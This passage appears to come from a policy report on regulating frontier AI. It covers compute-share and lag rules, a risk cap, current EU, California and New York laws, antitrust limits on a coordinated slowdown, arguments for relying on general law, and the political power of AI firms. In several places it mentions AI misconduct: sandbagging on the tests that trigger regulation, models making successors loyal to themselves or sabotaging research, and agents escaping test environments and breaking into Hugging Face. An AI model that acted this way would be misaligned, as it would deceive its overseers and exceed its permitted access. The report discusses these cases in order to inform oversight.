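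In the project's example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would therefore have at most 5,000 left for making its models more capable.

The regulator has to check how a company classifies its compute, which is hard because much research improves both safety and capability, and the company knows far more about the research than the regulator does. So the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used chips assigned to safety research to improve its products would then pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors.

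Publication also has a drawback. If companies must publish everything, they may keep their best code out of safety experiments, making the results less informative about their best models. The project would start with a safety share of about 5%, adjust the exceptions, and raise the share once the system worked. Even then, it assumes that a 25% safety share would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on capability. In the example, that would double the effect of the 5,000 remaining chips.

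Companies could also get around the customer share. An outside firm could buy access to a model, use it to generate training data, and sell the data back. The project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors inside each company would check compliance with both bans, with help from whistleblowers.

A lag on research models would bar a company from using an AI in its research until some time, perhaps nine months, after the AI finished training. A company that finished a model in January could sell it at once but could not use it to build a successor until October. Amodei's speed limit is a similar rule with a shorter wait.

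The regulator has to observe which model the company uses for capability research. Auditors would have to judge whether what a model was doing counted as AI research, which would sometimes be debatable. For example, an engineer might ask a new model to speed up code that the company uses both to serve customers and to train its next system.

The lag slows progress most if AI is improving itself rapidly, and hardly at all if it isn't. This makes it politically attractive, because people who think fears of rapid self-improvement are exaggerated should expect it to have little effect. The lag would also give the public experience with each model before that model helped build the next, and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own goals.

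Under a cap on risk, several outside organisations would each estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible takeover by AI. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit, such as 1% a month.

That figure is based on several guesses. One is that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all programming to beating top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75% chance of a takeover on the way. Another is that regulation could cut that chance to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. With three companies, the limit works out at roughly 1% per company per month. The AI Futures Project calls this limit "enormously high". For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per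 flight hour.

A monthly limit also doesn't cap the total risk. Three companies that each stayed at exactly 1% a month would together create a risk of about 40% over 17 months and about 60% over 30 months. The government would therefore have to limit how long companies could remain near the cap.

Nobody can observe the danger directly, so the regulator would have to enforce the cap using assessors' judgment, and honest assessors might disagree by a factor of ten or more. The project admits that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of compute is much harder to abuse because it is the same for everyone.

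The project nevertheless considers a well-run risk cap the best of its four options. Suppose a company catches one of its models trying to make the next model loyal to itself. Under a compute rule, the company could keep using that model with less compute. A risk cap would give the company a strong reason to withdraw it. Unlike a rule about speed, a cap would also reward companies for choosing safer but more expensive methods.

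The AI Futures Project would start with the pause, then adopt either the compute shares or the lag, and introduce the risk cap once competent assessors existed. This seems the right order because governments are currently least able to administer the rules that matter most.

All four proposals face the same objection about China as the Sanders-Casar bill. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China would have fewer American advances to copy. It also argues that racing achieves little while companies cannot stop a foreign government from stealing their models. If China came close to overtaking them, American companies could speed up again.

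The plan to speed up again is not very reassuring, because American companies would then have more capable systems than they have today and be racing a rival about level with them. The year gained would have to produce either much better safety methods or an agreement with China. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends using the existing talks between the two governments to prepare ways of verifying such an agreement.

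### What the law already requires

Three laws already impose some of the conditions that supporters of licensing want, but none limits how fast a company may improve its models.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | Test the model, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties apply since August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
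| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations in training and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

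Under all three laws, a company can release a new model without first getting permission. The EU's law comes closest to requiring a licence. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, and the Commission can examine the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. But the Commission would usually act after the release, whereas an aviation regulator decides beforehand.

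California's SB 53 relies mainly on public scrutiny. A large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if the developer fails to follow it. A company that promises little therefore has little to comply with, but journalists, investors and competitors can see what it has promised. The law also covers some activity before a model's release by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

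The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

The penalties also differ greatly. The EU's maximum fine for a company with an annual turnover of 50 billion euros is 1.5 billion. A single violation in California would cost the same company at most about ten minutes' revenue. Bad publicity might cost more than the fine, but a company in a close race could easily decide to accept both.

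The United States has no comparable federal law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A later federal law could replace the state laws with something weaker. Amodei opposes that and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. He also thinks compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits over the harm it causes.

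### Rules that change as people learn

More efficient training will make all these thresholds out of date, just as it would weaken the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Lawmakers also don't know which of today's worries will matter, which is the early ignorance Collingridge described. Adaptive regulation tries to address that ignorance by building revision into the law from the start.

One method is scheduled review. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, at first required countries only to halve their use of the main harmful chemicals by the end of the century. It also required them to reassess the science at least every four years. By 1990 they had agreed to stop using those chemicals almost completely. The EU AI Act similarly allows the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology must recommend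 updates to the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

Ozone loss took decades, so a review every four years was frequent enough. If frontier models change substantially every few months, even a yearly review could come too late.

Lawmakers can also give a rule an expiry date, which forces them to decide again once they know more. But the rule may then lapse simply because they cannot agree. The US ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, ended in 2004 when Congress failed to renew it. Someone who fears an irreversible mistake should prefer a pause on AI that continues until Congress lifts it, because the companies would have to win a vote to end it. Someone who mainly fears losing the benefits of AI should prefer a pause that expires automatically, since its supporters would have to win a second vote to keep it.

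Lawmakers can set a trigger now for later action without settling the date in advance, as long as they can recognise the event when it happens. The AI Futures Project proposes starting aggressive pacing at about the time AI can fully automate programming, which it defines as the point when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start immediately.

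A rule triggered by an AI milestone may be hard to apply. The project itself warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached the milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones, or the government may have changed its mind. Companies could also train their models to do badly on the tests that trigger the rule. The project thinks auditors could usually detect this, for example by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

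Its members do agree on starting moderate trials now, such as a safety share of 5% to 20%. These trials are probably the best use of an adaptive rule. They cost relatively little and are easy to reverse, as Collingridge wanted, and they would give regulators practice before they needed it. But an official who can tighten a limit without a new law can usually loosen it too, and the companies will constantly ask for that.

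### Can competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Antitrust law is an obstacle to Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If four carmakers agreed to delay better engines, their customers could sue, and an agreement among four AI companies to delay better models looks rather similar.

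Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay and called for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

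*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a suit that four subscribers filed on September 18 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The subscribers allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and an order to stop. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They rely on public statements and press reports, and they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

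The case is weakest on whether there was an agreement. American courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as an agreement without further evidence, and executives can say publicly that slower progress would be wise without promising one another anything. Lehane's statement is more awkward for the companies because it confirms that they were working together. Much depends on whether they were discussing test methods or release dates.

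Good intentions may not protect AI companies that agree to slow down. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A court could likewise reject AI companies' attempt to defend a slowdown by arguing that racing is unsafe.

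Most of the antitrust experts whose answers are collected in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the government. One says industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggest business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favorable letter would reassure companies that the government does not intend to challenge them, but private customers could still sue, as the four subscribers did.

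Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are harsher and call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests, and that the companies don't need an exemption for much of what they want to do. If so, the dispute over an exemption is mainly about agreements on the pace of development, which are the hardest kind to defend.

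A company can lawfully slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model. OpenAI also paused training in September after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment, according to a headline in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Companies can also ask the government to regulate them, which the subscribers say they don't object to. If Congress then required every company to slow down, the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with one another.

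The antitrust objection is therefore serious for a voluntary slowdown but weak against a compulsory one, and it strengthens the case for legislation. One of the Chamber's experts opposes an antitrust exemption for this reason. The expert argues that the government should regulate frontier AI before harm occurs, because the leading developers have already shown that their incentives will not keep people safe.

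## The case for waiting and relying on general law

Bans, pauses and licences require lawmakers to write rules for systems that nobody has built yet. Some lawyers and economists expect lawmakers to do this badly. They also think it is mostly unnecessary, because negligence, fraud, contract and criminal law already apply to anyone who causes harm with AI.

The law professor Gregory Dickinson fully defends waiting and relying on general law in *Law Proofing the Future* (January 2026). He wants people to be free to build and sell a new technology without asking permission, and courts to hold them responsible if it injures someone. The policy writer Adam Thierer calls this permissionless innovation. Dickinson would still allow new laws, but thinks they should be rare, modest and general.

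### Wonder, fear and legislation

Dickinson thinks societies react to new technology in a cycle, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, and finally legislate against it. The Catholic Church hailed printing as a "divine art", but after the Reformation began it drew up an index of forbidden books. In 1954 American senators held hearings on whether comic books turned children into criminals, and the publishers agreed to censor themselves to avoid government censorship.

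Elevators are his best example. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform in New York and had an assistant cut the rope to show the crowd that his safety brake worked. Three years later a department store installed the first passenger elevator, but had to remove it because customers refused to use it. When elevators injured people, courts mostly applied the ordinary rule that owners must take reasonable care. Legislatures passed detailed statutes anyway. Many states prohibited anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that went faster than 200 feet a minute, or just over two miles an hour. Minnesota required operators to have a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

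Some of these laws were silly, but others required safety clutches and automatic doors. Dickinson's history also leans heavily on products such as novels and comics, which posed little physical danger. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also oppose drastic new rules for AI, but their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), lists steamboats, mines, meatpacking and aviation among the industries where companies neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

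The early history of railways is evidence that lawmakers can worry about the wrong danger. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, authorities in the early days of steam trains feared that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. An early railway law might well have limited speed and done nothing about the boilers, even though they were dangerous.

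### Why early rules may be bad and hard to fix

Dickinson explains such mistakes using the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge behind good economic decisions is scattered among countless people and nobody can collect it in one place. To write a good law on self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand the sensors and software, the state of local roads, and how much safety each person would give up for convenience, which people often don't know themselves until they have to choose. Researchers have studied alcohol for at least a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people, and Dickinson doubts that legislators can do better with AI.

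This is a strong argument against rules on how companies design chatbots. It is weaker against requiring companies to be able to shut down their own models, because that requirement depends very little on local circumstances or tastes.

Collingridge also started from how little we know, but he feared that the technology would become too entrenched to change. Dickinson fears that the law will become too entrenched. American agencies must write so many analyses and prepare for so many lawsuits that they avoid updating their rules. Regulators also have reasons to be too careful. If the Food and Drug Administration approves a harmful medicine, the public blames it, but few people notice the patients who die waiting for a good one. A licensing agency for AI would probably feel the same pressure, unless the industry captured it first.

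Dickinson's main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers. In 1996 Congress extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The act makes it a crime to exceed authorised access, so once office computers were common, prosecutors could argue that an employee who broke company policy by checking private email had committed a crime. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons.

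The case supports Dickinson's trust in courts, although 25 years is a long time to wait for a court ruling. But the act went wrong because its wording was too broad, and Dickinson generally recommends broad wording. In fast-changing fields, he prefers standards such as "reasonable care" to precise rules because judges can apply a standard to technology its drafters never imagined, although prosecutors can do the same.

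### An AI agent that loses money

Suppose a furniture wholesaler lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. A fraudster emails the agent a forged notice that one supplier has changed banks, and the agent sends $200,000 to the fraudster's account.

General law can deal with much of this without rules specific to AI. The fraudster has committed a crime, and a court can order repayment if the police find them. The wholesaler probably still owes the supplier, who never received the money. The wholesaler can sue the company that sold it the agent if the product did not do what the contract promised. If that company advertised that the agent checked every change of bank details, knowing that it didn't, the wholesaler can also sue for fraud.

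If the contract limits the seller's liability to a year's fees, say $5,000, the wholesaler would prefer to sue for negligence or a defective product, but may be unable to show what went wrong inside the model. Dickinson offers several answers. Courts can presume carelessness when that kind of accident normally happens only through carelessness. A case against Toyota over sudden acceleration went ahead in 2013 even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the software bug.

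Courts could also make sellers pay regardless of fault, or adopt a test proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis. Under that test, an AI system performs reasonably if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and AI systems doing the same task. If payment fraud costs clients a weighted average of $500 a year, but only $300 with this agent, the seller was not negligent and the wholesaler gets nothing.

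These remedies work best for physical injuries, which are also the kind Dickinson has in mind when he suggests liability without fault. For purely financial losses, American courts usually limit a buyer to what the contract provides, so the wholesaler may recover only $5,000. Dickinson responds to cases like this by saying that not every loss entitles someone to compensation and that people can buy insurance.

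General law has a more serious gap if the agent does something that would be a crime for a person. Suppose the wholesaler asks it to find cheaper timber, and it breaks into a rival's computers to read the rival's price list. OpenAI's agents did something close to this to Hugging Face in July 2026. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who "intentionally" gains access without authorisation, but neither the wholesaler nor the developer intended the break-in, and a court can't imprison a program. The rival could still try to sue for negligence, but the criminal law might not apply to anyone.

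Lawsuits also deter less as the possible damage grows. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Fear of lawsuits would justify spending about a hundredth of what the danger warrants on safety. Congress could make such companies buy insurance, as most states do with drivers. But that would be a new rule made in advance, and insurers would struggle to cover a trillion dollars.

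### AI as a normal technology

Waiting is safer if harm arrives slowly enough for courts and companies to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to have that time. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and under human direction.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates AI methods, such as a new language model, from the applications that companies build with them and from the adoption of those applications. A method can improve quickly, but it changes society only when people reorganise their work around it. Edison opened his first central power station nearly 40 years before electricity made much difference to productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative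 AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption of AI should be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Hospitals, for example, become careful after failures like that of a tool the software company Epic sold them for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help when the doctor has not yet noticed the illness.

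Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very capable system would have little power until people gave it some. They expect organisations to try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, and to reject one that misinterprets its instructions. A deceptive system might behave well during the trial, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it too. Their view seems too relaxed, given how long OpenAI took to discover the Hugging Face breach.

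Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from any source. For example, email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders regardless of who or what designed the sequence. They oppose licences for powerful models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such limits would become harsher as training became cheaper, and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose models might share the same weakness.

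They still want transparency requirements, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and safety rules for particular industries. This is closer to California's SB 53 than to Dickinson's position. They also think liability has important limits, because it is often hard to prove what caused a harm, and they acknowledge that adoption could happen too fast for regulators to intervene in time.

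### How the forecasts have held up

The economic forecast looked good in the spring of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson discussed the theory at length in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that he agreed with them about jobs. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures fit slow diffusion, but they would look much the same if rapid change were a year or two away.

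National figures are also a poor guide to adoption within AI companies. Amodei and METR both attribute much of the recent acceleration in AI to the use of AI in AI research. If they are right, adoption has been fast in the industry that matters most for loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made some concessions about what AI can do. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues questioned Google's report that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the code. But they accepted that there was mounting evidence of agents working on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. An August essay they list in *At a glance* is titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". It rests on two case studies, and its conclusion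 may not hold for long when models improve every few months.

The 2025 essay also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is narrow enough that it could hold even if an AI system won debates and raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers. Someone who wanted power also might not need to persuade people to act against their interests if they could change people's minds about what those interests were.

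The most important change concerns recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument for slow effects would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In a July keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the theory "unless and until" there is a discontinuity. He gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause, though he is not very worried about it.

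Still, in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project, Kapoor (2025) supported preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. This is milder than the ban Casar wants, but it limits development, and it comes from people who generally oppose such limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new model. Thompson thinks such dangers justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that competitors can match the best models within months, so limits would give governments only a little time, which they should use to protect hospitals, schools and power grids.

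They also admit that the US government has done little of this work and is not good at it, which is a serious problem for a strategy that depends on many agencies working together. A government that cannot help hospitals secure their computers might also run a licensing system badly, but licensing would at least involve far fewer organisations.

### The Trump administration's policy

The Trump administration opposes most new limits on AI companies. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that sought to override state AI laws. His main reason, The Regulatory Review reports, was national competitiveness. Trump has suggested that the country that wins the race to superintelligence wins everything. If so, any rule that slows American companies is dangerous. The administration has also pressed the European Union to loosen its AI Act and opposes international limits at the United Nations.

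Trump also objects to making companies follow different rules in each state. The Dispatch's *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* cites a count of 636 state bills on AI in 2024. Most bills never become law, but a small company might still struggle to keep track of those that do. This is a good argument for a single federal law, but a weak one for having no law. An executive order also cannot by itself repeal a state law such as California's SB 53.

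The administration also intervenes directly instead of leaving AI to the courts alone. It uses export controls on chips, arranged the voluntary safety accord of September 2026, and before that designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Dickinson warns that officials with wide discretion tend to use it against people they dislike. A clear statute that applied equally to every company might therefore be closer to his ideal than a policy of few rules and case-by-case pressure.

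### Can courts restore lost control?

The main objection to waiting is that courts compensate people after harm, and some harms would leave nobody able to enforce a judgment. A court can make a carmaker pay for a crash, but if people had lost control of an AI system, its owner could not obey a court order to switch it off.

In their Regulatory Review article, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They think lawmakers can start now because they can revise their rules later. Dickinson would reply that lawmakers rarely revise them, and Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser accept that rules tend to persist. The Supreme Court did eventually narrow the hacking law, but nobody could count on a similar correction after a reversal of power.

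Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system does enormous damage against its users' or developers' intentions, a speculative risk whose true probability may be zero. They also think people can keep control by giving each system only the access it needs and by installing automatic cut-offs. Regulators tightened stock exchanges' cut-offs only after the "flash crash" of 2010, but an AI developer would need them in place before an accident.

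Other opponents of early rules accept that AI is dangerous. *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats misuse and misalignment as real risks but argues that they would be handled badly by governments, which protect small, well-organised groups and have little reason to care about the distant future. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) discusses a similar tension in the work of the policy analyst Dean Ball. It accepts that dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons are hard to dismiss, but sees a strong case against broad rules made in advance. The International Center for Law & Economics stresses that regulators can gain valuable information by waiting, and wants any AI rules to have expiry dates.

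People who favor waiting have different reasons, so different evidence should change their minds. Those who doubt the danger should become more willing to regulate if AI systems keep escaping their developers' control. Those who already accept the danger but distrust governments would learn little from another escape, and would need to see a regulator do the job well. A small trial of the kind the AI Futures Project proposes could provide that evidence, but lawmakers would have to stop waiting, at least temporarily, to run it.

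Defenders of general law could also point out that courts can sometimes act before harm occurs, by issuing an injunction against a company whose plans threaten serious injury. But a judge would need convincing evidence, and the company that built an unreleased model has most of the evidence about it. General law would therefore work better with at least one new rule, a duty to disclose dangerous incidents and test results.

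LawAI, a group that studies AI law, builds a broader policy on this idea in *Radical Optionality*. The paper treats it as a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, but as deeply uncertain how. It argues that delay carries its own risks, and that governments should first build the capacity to understand AI and act quickly. They could do much of this without forbidding anyone to build anything, which fits Dickinson's preference for modest laws. It would also give officials a better chance of recognising when waiting was no longer safe.

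## The case for curbing the companies that control AI

General law, with or without a duty to disclose, would leave the most capable AI in the hands of a few companies. Some critics think this is the real danger. They want governments to confront the firms that own the models, chips and data, along with the states allied with those firms. They see no need to settle whether AI could one day overrule humanity, because a few executives already make decisions about AI that most people have no power to change.

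In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the law professor Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that the most important divide over AI may be between public and private power, more than between the West and China or between rich and poor countries. The research behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. Chesterman compares these companies to the East India Company, which by his account controlled half of world trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. Today's companies have no comparable army or share of world trade, but he thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

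He traces the problem to a mismatch between who would benefit from restraining the companies and who has the power to do it. Users would benefit, but one customer leaving makes no difference. The companies could restrain themselves but would lose profits. Governments could step in, but they fear driving innovation abroad, and the companies have stronger legal teams.

Some governments have also moved closer to the industry. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes how technology executives travelled with Trump to the Middle East and leading industry figures took government posts overseeing AI. Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023, then said in May 2025 that it was unnecessary. But the administration also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shows that the alliance has limits.

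### Who decides what AI is for

In *Power and Progress* (2023), one of three books that Chesterman reviews, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson attack the belief that machines which raise output will also raise wages, which they call the productivity bandwagon. They argue that workers in early industrial societies gained from new machines partly because they organised and forced the owners to share. Since the 1970s, American unions have weakened, and companies have directed much of their innovation at replacing workers and monitoring those who remain.

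American tax law encourages companies to replace workers with machines. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that a company pays a fifth as much tax when it buys equipment or software to do a job as when it hires people to do it. They would reduce that advantage, tax digital advertising, and deny patents to surveillance technology. They want companies to build tools that make workers more useful, and they expect this to happen only if unions, journalists and voters push for it.

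Their argument bears directly on gradual disempowerment, because managers who answer to shareholders currently usually decide when AI takes over a person's work.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, goes further in its report *Artificial Power*. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) write that AI "isn't just being used by us, it's being used on us", and argue that talk of human-level AI, national competition and unstoppable progress hides how a few firms are taking over markets and public institutions. In November 2026 the institute still contrasted real safety concerns with "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

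The institute has a point about incentives, since a company looks more valuable if people think it is about to build the most powerful machine in history. But a claim that helps a company can still be true. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, regardless of who benefits from talking about it.

### What the industry spends on politics

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists in the United States, more than a quarter, worked on AI at least once in 2025. Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from that work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

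The older technology companies still spend the most on lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI. But the newer companies are catching up. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. These totals don't show what the companies asked for, and some of the companies favour more oversight.

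The industry also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money does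 not go to elections.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The money achieved little in November. The industry's largest spending on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. According to Sledge, by late October the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending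 into contested general election races, apparently because they had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

The industry cannot simply buy Congress, but it may not need to if lawmakers worry enough about being the next target. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, which the AI networks copied, get much of their leverage from that fear, and that their defeats have reduced that leverage. The AI networks have probably lost some leverage too, but they can easily afford to try again. According to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, Anthropic alone has committed to $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, more than 5,000 times what all the AI super PACs spent.

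Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) proposes stronger disclosure rules and better enforcement of the separation between super PACs and candidates. These measures would prevent donors from influencing elections secretly or in coordination with a campaign. They would not stop Andreessen or Brockman, whose donations are already public. Limiting how much donors can spend would require either a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court decision overturning *Citizens United* (2010). A limit would also restrict donors who want stricter rules for AI, including Amodei.

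### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic shows how few people can control a leading developer. It set out its voting structure in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public, and Lichtenberg (2026) describes it in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. There are five classes of stock, of which four matter most for control:

| Class | Holder | Power |
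|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders in part | At most 49.9% of the vote, however many shares exist |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

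Anthropic's founders could use a single share to outvote every outside shareholder, even if all of those shareholders wanted the company to stop training larger models. If most of the founders could not agree on how to vote, the share's votes would be split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company.

But the trust, rather than the founders, chooses most of the board, and its trustees elect their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust's governing agreement was not public shortly before the filing. Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October, so seven founders and four trustees held the deciding votes.

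This arrangement has a safety advantage, because investors who want faster growth cannot replace cautious leaders. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their own reasons to rush. But if the leaders were reckless, nobody outside the company could remove them. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its investors' interests against a wider good. The public, however, has no vote on what that good is.

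Companies can also be controlled without votes. Amazon and Google have almost no votes at Anthropic, but they rent it computing power and could do it great harm by refusing to renew. Formal authority can also be weak in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned, and most of the board had to step down. Chesterman quotes "The money always wins" as a common verdict on the affair.

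### Splitting companies and opening their infrastructure

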